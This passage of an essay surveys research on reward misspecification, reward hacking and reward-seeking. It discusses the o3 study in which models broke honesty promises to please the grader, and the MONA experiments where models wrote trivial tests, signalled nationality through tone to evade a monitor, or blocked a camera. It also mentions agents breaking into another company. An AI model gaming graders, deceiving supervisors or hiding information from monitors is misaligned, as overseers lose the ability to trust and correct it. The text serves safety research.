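Their example has three states, and a language student and an AI tutor fit it quite well. In an ordinary week, nothing much happens and the true reward is 0. When an exam comes round, the student spends a week cramming, which is unpleasant and has a reward of −1. The next week the student passes, for a reward of 20, and then ordinary life resumes. Suppose that an ordinary period lasts 50 weeks on average. A tutor that gets the student through every exam then achieves an average weekly reward of

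$$\frac{50 \times 0 - 1 + 20}{52} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose the designer gives the tutor a reward of +1 for each week of cramming, because cramming is a good sign. Getting the student through the exam now scores 21/52, or about 0.40 a week. But the tutor could score 1 a week by keeping the student cramming for ever and never letting them take the exam. Under the true reward, this policy scores −1 a week, the worst possible score. Any reward for cramming above about 0.39 has the same effect. A pass still earns far more than a week of cramming, but the student can pass only about once a year and could cram every week.

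Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing the true reward r with the value function V, the quantity that a critic tries to predict:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V$$

Beta is the share of the mixture that comes from value. They prove that even a small fixed share leads to the worst possible policy in their example if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance long enough.

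This mistake is easy to make when interpreting people's choices. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, in which case a healthier ice cream would suit her better. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which is true. Similarly, someone comparing two short clips of the student might prefer the one that shows cramming because of the exam that follows.

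Common methods of learning a reward from comparisons of clips assume that people judge only what is in each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider what each clip leads to, and the method has unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. For the student, with an ordinary week set at 0, the learned reward would be about 18.3 for a week of cramming and about 19.6 for the week of passing. A tutor that maximised this reward would keep the student cramming as long as a pass was worth more than about 1.02.

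This result gives some support to Silver and Sutton's complaint about prejudgement. A rater who scores the cramming before the exam has to forecast its effect, while a user who reports afterwards how things went has much less to forecast. But many of the measured signals in their essay are also means to other ends. Most people care about their step count because walking makes them healthier, and an agent rewarded for daily steps has a reason to keep them walking whether or not it still helps.

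LeCun's planner may have a similar weakness. The formula in his 2022 paper adds the critic's prediction to the hard-wired cost at every step, so a plan that stays on the verge of success could get credit for the same future success many times. Counting the critic's prediction only at the last step would avoid this.

The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in larger environments where the rewarding states are hard to return to and the unrewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat, but they haven't proved it. They also doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example also doesn't include anyone who can object. A student who had been cramming for months would presumably complain, and the outer loop of Silver and Sutton's scheme could then lower the reward for cramming.

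### Why more capability could mean more harm

The claim that the danger grows with the agent's abilities is central to Byrnes's argument, but neither result so far shows this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address the claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on outcomes. Such a reward lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In imitation, an agent is instead judged on its actions, by whether a person would have taken them.

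Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts on the output of an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. It is useless, but its incompetence makes it safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random score computed from its camera images. It understands the world well enough to rearrange it, and the images that score highest may look nothing like the world as we know it. They set a safety threshold between the two robots' results and call anything below it catastrophic.

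The agent in their model knows exactly how its actions affect the world and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer tells it about the true preferences in a message measured in bits, each of which answers one yes-or-no question. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

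A user who rated their satisfaction from one to five every day for ten years would supply at most about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. That is very little information to describe one person's preferences, let alone those of everyone a powerful agent could affect. A reward network that started as a language model would contain much more, because people write so much about what they value. Whether this would be enough depends on how complicated human preferences are, which nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic, and say their results apply to any objective that today's AI industry produces.

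One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get any change accepted, so it could hardly cause a blackout. An agent that can rewrite the control software, pass every test and anticipate its reviewers could do much more good and much more harm.

The theorem assumes that the reward stays fixed and that it contains no information about the agent's particular environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences. Silver and Sutton's scheme would break both assumptions. A user's complaint about a paint shaker changes the reward in response to something that happened in that user's home, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a reward that users keep correcting. But Silver and Sutton's footnote can also be read as making good feedback the agent's one overall objective. That objective doesn't change and depends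 only on outcomes, so an agent that pursued it would be much closer to the one in the theorem.

LeCun's intrinsic cost is closer still, because it scores predicted states and stays fixed while the agent runs.

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the agent is perfect. Any real agent will misunderstand parts of the world and miss the best policy, and according to the paper's result on limited capability, these failings can be beneficial. A developer can't use the theorem to determine how capable an agent can become before the benefit turns into danger, because that depends on the unknown difference between the proxy and what people really want.

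### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Silver and Sutton would answer these theorems by pointing out that people can change a bad reward. There is experimental evidence that this can work. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that somebody wrote by hand and learn a correction to it:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

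The correction g is a neural network whose input is a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The method, preference-based reward repair, goes through a cycle:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour, along with examples from a *reference policy*, such as a simple set of rules or an older system.
3. Ask which of two examples is better, one from each source.
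4. Adjust the correction to fit all the answers so far, and train the agent again.

Suppose the fitness assistant uses the shaking machine and the sedative, which scored 1.10 before the developer capped the reward for steps. The reference policy is the honest plan, which scored 0.7325. The user prefers the honest plan, so the correction has to close a gap of about 0.37, either by raising the honest plan's score or by lowering the score for the tricks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues design the training to favour lowering the score for the tricks, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour. The training also discourages changes to the rewards for examples that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both preferences weaken over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

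Unlike the three weights, the correction can respond to the moment when the assistant attaches the tracker to the machine, but only if that moment is recorded and the person comparing the two plans knows about it.

On benchmarks that Pan and colleagues designed to study reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, even when the original reward had led to very poor behaviour. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a reward can produce terrible behaviour even when only a few of its entries are wrong. These findings are encouraging for Silver and Sutton, who hope a small amount of feedback can guide a large amount of learning.

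It also shows how strict Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is. A repaired reward almost certainly still ranks some pair of policies differently from the true reward, so it would fail their test, even though the agents can do well on it.

But the experiments made the feedback much more reliable than it would be in a home. A program, rather than a person, compared the examples using the true reward. Some randomness made its answers sometimes wrong, but nobody could drug or mislead it. The agents also had no way to avoid the next round of training. The experiments therefore test whether a modest amount of honest feedback contains enough information to repair a reward, but not Byrnes's main objection, that a capable agent would interfere with the feedback or prepare for the repair.

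Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the *regret* of one version of their method, meaning the total reward it loses while learning, grows no faster than that of an earlier method, apart from a constant factor. The proof applies to small problems with a finite number of situations, and assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. Adding up losses also makes sense only if a new round can begin after a bad one, which may not be possible if, for example, a patient has had a dangerous overdose.

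### A promise to a supervisor

Some language models now appear to adjust their behaviour to what they expect will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work.

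Reward seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a model hacks its reward if it gets a high score in an unintended way, and seeks reward if it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it, by deciding not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably catch it. That model behaves well, but perhaps only where it expects somebody to check.

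Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the developer wants. Telling a model that its grader rewards something else isn't a good way to tell them apart, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised one such comparison as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

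Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them on made-up documents. According to OpenAI, these looked like academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treated some claim as true. The team trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the opposite. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could finish only by breaking their promise to a supervisor to be honest.

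The team tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

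The late version kept its promise when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, but hardly ever when it had learned that only the company's leaders did. It sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Without the documents, it broke the promise about as often as when the documents favoured finishing. The early version broke the promise more often before it saw either set of documents than after, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

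The researchers found a similar trend with choices that have no moral significance. In one set of documents, users preferred one way of writing a loop and the grader preferred another. Across 14 coding tests and three such style choices, o3 sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The results changed much less when the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers.

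Training a model to cheat made it much more sensitive to the grader. Changing the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack its rewards. This suggests that leaving loopholes in some training tasks may affect a model's behaviour beyond those tasks.

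The o3 results come from a single training run and from versions that OpenAI did not release in that form. They show what reinforcement learning did before safety training, not how the finished product behaved. In one attempted replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it carries less weight than the original study, but it is a reason to doubt that every such training run produces reward-seekers. Meinke is more confident, writing that today's models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

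He also uses reward-seeking to explain the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that presumably no training task had rewarded OpenAI's agents for breaking into another company, so they must have worked out that doing so would help them score well. LeCun's explanation that the sandboxes were badly designed could also be right, but better sandboxes would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

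### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, predicts that training a model on more kinds of tasks could make it more likely to seek reward. With the same total amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. Developers usually hope that this variety will make a model's good behaviour more general. The paper introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training.

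The basic mechanism is similar to natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists developed to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where z records whether an attempt shows the trait, w is how successful the attempt is, and the bars mean averages. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and thinks about the grader in half of them. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. That gives 30 successes with the trait and 20 without. If the next version copies the successful attempts, it will think about the grader 60% of the time, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. The researchers confirmed the pattern in a small artificial model. A trait that went along with success became more common, and one that went along with failure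 became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread at all.

Task variety matters because it affects how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training attempts roughly evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 attempts to develop if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are 1,000. In both cases, the habit of working out what the grader rewards can improve over all 10,000 attempts, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

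*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, works this out in a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. With enough variety of tasks, reward-seeking wins if it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It can win even if it is very rare at the start, but it then needs more kinds of task. The essay lists several unrealistic assumptions in the model, including that getting better at a task with one approach doesn't help with the other. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so variety should favour plenty of useful skills as well.

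The prediction is plausible and consistent with the o3 results, but those results don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from one training run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. A direct test would train several copies of a model, each with the same amount of computation, and change only the number of kinds of task.

### What carries over to agents without human data

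All the models in these experiments began by learning to predict human text, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent like Silver's superlearner. There are good reasons to think such an agent would be less prone to reward-seeking, at least at first. A language model has read about graders, tests and reward models before its reinforcement learning begins. Like the boat, an agent with no human data starts without these concepts, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen reward-seeking unless it first appears.

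There are also good reasons to expect worse. The boat shows that an agent can game its reward without knowing that it has one, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that the same could be true of an agent that forces its user to exercise forever. Reward-seeking is therefore only one way to reach the outcomes Byrnes fears, and the lack of human data rules out at most that one.

The starting point may matter for good habits too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which what a model learns depends heavily on how it behaved when reinforcement learning began. A strategy that is already common gets practised and rewarded more often. A language model starts with many honest ways of doing a task because people have written about them. This gives honest strategies an early advantage, although the late version of o3 shows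 that they can still lose out to dishonest ones. An agent trained from scratch would not have that advantage.

Such an agent might not stay ignorant of its reward for long, either. Silver and Sutton want their agents to predict what users will say next, and user feedback can change the reward. An agent with a good world model would probably discover this connection by itself. It would also meet an enormous variety of situations, which van der Weij and colleagues expect to favour general strategies. Because it would never stop learning, there would always be feedback to respond to. That could keep it behaving well for longer, but it would also give it a lasting reason to control the feedback.

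On balance, the theorems apply better to a superlearner than the o3 results do. They make no assumptions about language or human data, and a superlearner could also make the mistakes they describe. The o3 study is better evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken good habits than of how an agent that never had them would behave.

A more direct experiment would adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to agents trained from scratch. Researchers could build a simulated world with many households, in which each agent serves a simulated user and a visible panel determines its reward. During training, the panel would reward what the user wants. One copy of the agent would then watch other agents earn rewards from panels that favour one thing, while a second copy would watch panels that favour the opposite. These observations would replace the made-up documents used in the original method.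 If the two copies began to behave differently while their user's wishes stayed the same, they would be following the panel.

The researchers could repeat this with ten kinds of household and with a thousand, using the same amount of computation for each. They could also test a second group of agents that first learned to imitate people. If the second group sided with the user more often, and still did so after long training, that would be good evidence that learning to imitate people first protects against reward-seeking.

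The experiment would test the dispute between Byrnes and Silver by having the simulated users also correct the reward whenever they disliked the result. The agents would be able to hide their behaviour from the users, but hiding would put them at a slight disadvantage at first and benefit them only over a long period. Byrnes would expect the agents to start hiding once they could plan far enough ahead. If the agents became much better planners and still let the users correct them, Silver and Sutton would have the kind of evidence that their essay lacks.

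## Two proposed repairs: short horizons and human-like social drives

The fitness assistant had a reason to hide its tricks only because hiding them would earn it more reward later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way of training agents that removes this reason. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is trained to look only one step ahead, and an overseer judges whether each step is likely to be good in the long run.

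### An overseer in place of the critic

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the reward for acting now. The second is all the reward the agent can expect afterwards, which a critic learns to predict from earlier results. MONA removes the second term and adds an approval score instead:

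$$r(s_i,a) \;+\; r^A(s_i,a)$$

The approval r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research team, but must score the action without seeing its results.

Suppose each step of the fitness assistant's training is one day. Under MONA, reward from later days never counts towards today's action, so hiding the tricks only lowers the assistant's reward by 0.01, and training discourages it unless the overseer prefers hiding by more than that. But using the tricks openly still earns 0.80, more than the honest plan's 0.7325. For training to favor the honest plan, the overseer would have to prefer it to the open tricks by more than 0.0675.

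MONA therefore targets what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step* reward hacking, which requires at least two steps. It does not prevent single-step hacks, but the researchers expect these to be easier to detect and less harmful, because a single step gives an agent less room to tamper with its evaluation.

They also prove that training under MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so an agent that had picked up a long-term goal in some other way might still pursue it.

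### Easy tests and biased loans

In two experiments with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether rewards from the second step also influenced what the model learned to do in the first.

In one experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit the missing check for thoroughness. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, MONA got a lower training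 reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the applications so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

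$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed how little money was left over. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

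The loan result matters beyond MONA because it shows that ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, without anyone suggesting a code.

### A camera and a learned overseer

In the team's remaining experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent earned a point for every box, so it could score twice by first blocking the camera's view. The approval came from a policy trained to push in only one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original team's released data and adds a small trial with an overseer that had to learn what to approve.

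| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned overseer used two simple classifiers, one to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The agent never hacked, but it hardly ever did the task either. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned to do anything. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The trial is too small to show whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

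The original team had tested a different kind of imperfection by adding random errors to the approval. The agent then had to look more than one step ahead to do the task at all, but if it looked too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again. A fairly wide range of horizons in between still worked. Random errors are a mild test because they don't consistently favour a hack.

### Why the overseer must not see the results

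Some ways of calculating approval bring the hacking back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on a frozen copy of the model's decision after it read the summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again. Approval has to depend on whether an action seems good in advance. If the overseer bases approval on an action's results, the agent is again trained on the results that the designers had removed.

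This is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to. A MONA agent could still earn a grounded reward for something it achieves within a single step. For a slower benefit, such as relief from insomnia, its training would depend on what the overseer believed in advance.

Filan (2025) raised another difficulty when interviewing Lindner, who worked on MONA, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. An overseer might approve a bad plan because they correctly predict a good result but miss the bad way the agent will get it. This doesn't happen if the overseer can't foresee that the plan will pay off, since they then have no reason to approve it, or if they understand exactly how it will pay off, since they will then reject it. For example, the fitness assistant might sign its user up with a coaching firm whose clients always record excellent step counts. The overseer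 would approve, not knowing that the firm used machines to shake the clients' step counters.

Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially if the overseer relied on something like a prediction market, where some traders might know about the machines and bet on the good numbers. He thought it would be uncommon when a person imagined the plan step by step. That seems reasonable for plans a person can follow, but an agent that hires firms or writes other programs will often propose plans whose details nobody can follow.

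Filan also noticed that an easy test can be just as correct as a hard one, so a strict score for correctness would not reward the coding model for writing hard tests. Lindner thought that the scoring model had probably favoured thorough tests a little. Even without that, he said, the model would not have started out writing trivial tests, and MONA would not have trained it to. Something similar happened in the loan experiment, when an error reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, probably because it already tended not to before this training began.

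Both cases suggest that MONA works partly by leaving a model's existing good habits alone. An agent like Silver's superlearner would not have learned such habits from people. The camera agent had none either, yet MONA worked even when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. But the approval in that experiment came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, and nobody would have such a policy for a hard real-world problem.

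### Discoveries that MONA would rule out

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of "Move 37", which experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that the move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn, because people could not foresee its value. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from experience largely so that they can make discoveries like this one.

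In Go, a strange plan that wins is good, because winning is all that matters. When the reward is imperfect, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of plan. How much performance this loses depends on how well an agent can do with plans that people understand once they see them.

A MONA agent can probably do better than its overseer could alone. The researchers prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn afterwards, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. This is because the agent chooses the best action at each step, assuming the expert will then take over. A developer could use the improved agent as the next expert and repeat the process. But repeating it many times is a standard form of ordinary reinforcement learning, and would bring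 back the long-range optimisation that MONA removes.

Lindner is hopeful because he thinks judging ideas is easier than inventing them. He often recognises a great research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought that even Move 37 might have won a top player's approval, since Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how much better than the amateur it became. That would be a good test, because Go programs trained in the ordinary way show how much playing strength could be lost by training on approval instead.

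Shorter steps also require the overseer to supply more of the foresight. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a software agent, this might mean judging an hour's work instead of a day's. A more capable agent can do more damage in an hour, so its steps would have to be shorter.

Even shortening the horizon doesn't have a fully predictable effect. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the first path, which is the right one. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9 and chooses the wrong path, while an agent that looks three steps ahead chooses the right one again. Lindner said that because of examples like this, the team found no assumptions it was happy with that would give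 strong guarantees.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still notice and fix most reward hacking. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that the method will often produce an agent that looks worse than one trained in the ordinary way. A company would have to accept a lower score to avoid a problem it might never have noticed. In the comments, a member of the team said the core group had moved on to other work and hoped others would test the method on more realistic tasks.

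### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes wants to keep long-term planning and change what the reward function responds to. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Even a penalty for lying is hard to get right, because a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects.

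Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He says this includes almost every reward function in the research literature. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), a longer companion piece, he argues that such rewards eventually produce agents that scheme. If an agent breaks a small rule unnoticed and gets what it wanted, training makes it more likely to break rules when nobody is watching, and over time this habit extends to much worse behaviour.

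People can resist the same temptation. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. He explains that the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself, and his brain treats this unpleasantness as a real punishment, much like the pain of a stubbed toe.

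He thinks the brain produces this reaction roughly as follows:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a touch.
2. While they are responding, a separate part of the brain learns which patterns of thought go with a person being there.
3. When nobody is there, this part stops learning but keeps working. It can now respond to the mere thought of a person, including one who is suffering.
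4. Its response feeds into the brain's reward function, so the thought itself brings a reward or a punishment.
5. The rest of the brain learns from this signal as it would from any other, and comes to dislike plans that hurt people who are out of sight.

The pause in the third step keeps compassion from wearing off. Without it, the brain would gradually learn that thoughts of an absent friend don't come with a face or a voice, and would stop responding to them. Byrnes uses spiders to illustrate the general problem. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, a person could stop the punishment by closing their eyes.

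Byrnes gives no equations, but a simple version for the fitness assistant might be

$$r_t = r_{\text{signals}}(t) - w\,p_\theta(z_t)$$

Here z_t is the activity inside the assistant's network, or roughly what it is thinking. The predictor p_θ estimates from 0 to 1 how strongly that activity involves someone being harmed, and w is a weight. The predictor's settings θ would change only while sensors confirmed that a person was present. With w at 0.1, an assistant that drugged the user while the predictor's output was 1 would score 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70 a day. This is lower than the honest plan's 0.7325, even if nobody discovered the sedative.

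This arrangement would also help with a weakness in LeCun's design, where a fixed cost is computed from an internal description that keeps changing. A predictor that resumed learning whenever people were around could keep up with the changes. But it would need regular contact with people and some way to tell from that contact how they really felt.

### Approval and pride

The other drive that interests Byrnes is the wish for approval. He thinks people find it rewarding when someone they admire thinks well of them, and that the mechanism that extends compassion to absent friends also makes imagined approval rewarding. He suggests that people imagine such approval perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that we sometimes call the resulting feeling pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing a pair at home alone.

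Pride matters for safety because it is about what a person is doing now. Feeling proud of being honest gives no direct reason to lie, gather resources or resist being switched off, whereas wanting to impress a friend tomorrow is a goal about the future and could motivate a lie. Byrnes expects useful agents to have goals about the future as well, and hopes that desires like pride would keep those goals in check.

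He once sketched how an AI that makes paperclips might combine the two. It would score each plan on how many paperclips there would be at the end and on how well the plan fitted the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The second score has to cover the whole plan, because if people only had to be in control at the end, the AI could take over, make its paperclips and then hand control back. LeCun's guardrails cover the whole predicted path for a similar reason, but a guardrail for human control would be much harder to write than one for the distance to a knife.

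### Why Byrnes has no working plan

The brain circuit is mostly a hypothesis. Byrnes says that the brain's innate drives mainly involve the hypothalamus and the brainstem, while neuroscientists interested in AI focus on other regions. After years of work on the problem, he wants detailed maps of the brain's wiring and other experiments to test what he calls "armchair hypothesizing". He told one commenter that people dispute even whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, and that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

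Many people care about strangers they will never meet, and this fact is much better established than any explanation of it. But Byrnes says only that the human reward function leads to compassion "at least, sometimes", which is a low standard for an agent more powerful than any person.

Copying the mechanism would mean deciding when an agent's desires should stop changing. If they adjust to the reward for too long, they also fit its mistakes, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. If they stop adjusting too early, which he calls under-sculpting, they depend on accidents of the agent's early experience, and the agent has to extend half-formed ideas of right and wrong to unfamiliar situations. He considers a single cutoff for all desires too crude. In his account, human compassion avoids the worst of both problems by pausing one kind of learning in one kind of situation, but he has no general rule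 for choosing what to pause in an AI.

A reward based on an agent's thoughts can also be gamed. People turn away from pictures of a famine, and they can learn to think of their enemies as less than human. An agent might likewise avoid thoughts that lower its reward, or come to think about its users in a way the predictor didn't recognise. Pausing the predictor's learning would not stop the agent's thoughts from changing. Byrnes has warned that training an agent against a detector of bad thoughts would teach it to hide them, and his own proposal would need some protection against this. The loan model hid information only from a monitor of its written summaries, but it did so after fairly little training.

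Another weakness of approval is that its effect depends on whose approval the agent wants. Byrnes describes someone who mocks a stranger for wearing skinny jeans and feels proud because his friends would agree. An agent that admired the wrong people, or an imaginary audience that approved of everything it did, could be proud of almost anything.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved these problems. He offers five overlapping ways of thinking about rewards and says he isn't yet sure how they fit together. LeCun's list of drives also includes empathy, but neither has written a reward function that would produce it. One commenter on the longer piece wanted to see how the brain's mechanism might translate into machine-learning systems, and that explanation is the main thing missing. Byrnes adds that it would also be good to know if no reward function can make a powerful agent care about people.

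### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of a powerful agent. It would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a drug would harm a patient, it would estimate the chance of harm but have no preference about what the doctor did next. The obvious objection is that users will want an AI that acts. Byrnes, writing about agents in general, compares their appeal to that of hiring unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour, each able to found and run a company. A user could also turn the predictor into a simple agent by asking which of many plans would earn the most money and then carrying out that plan.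 Bengio and his colleagues partly anticipate this demand by suggesting that a Scientist AI could check the actions of other AI agents and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. That might make those agents much safer, but someone would still have to give them their goals.
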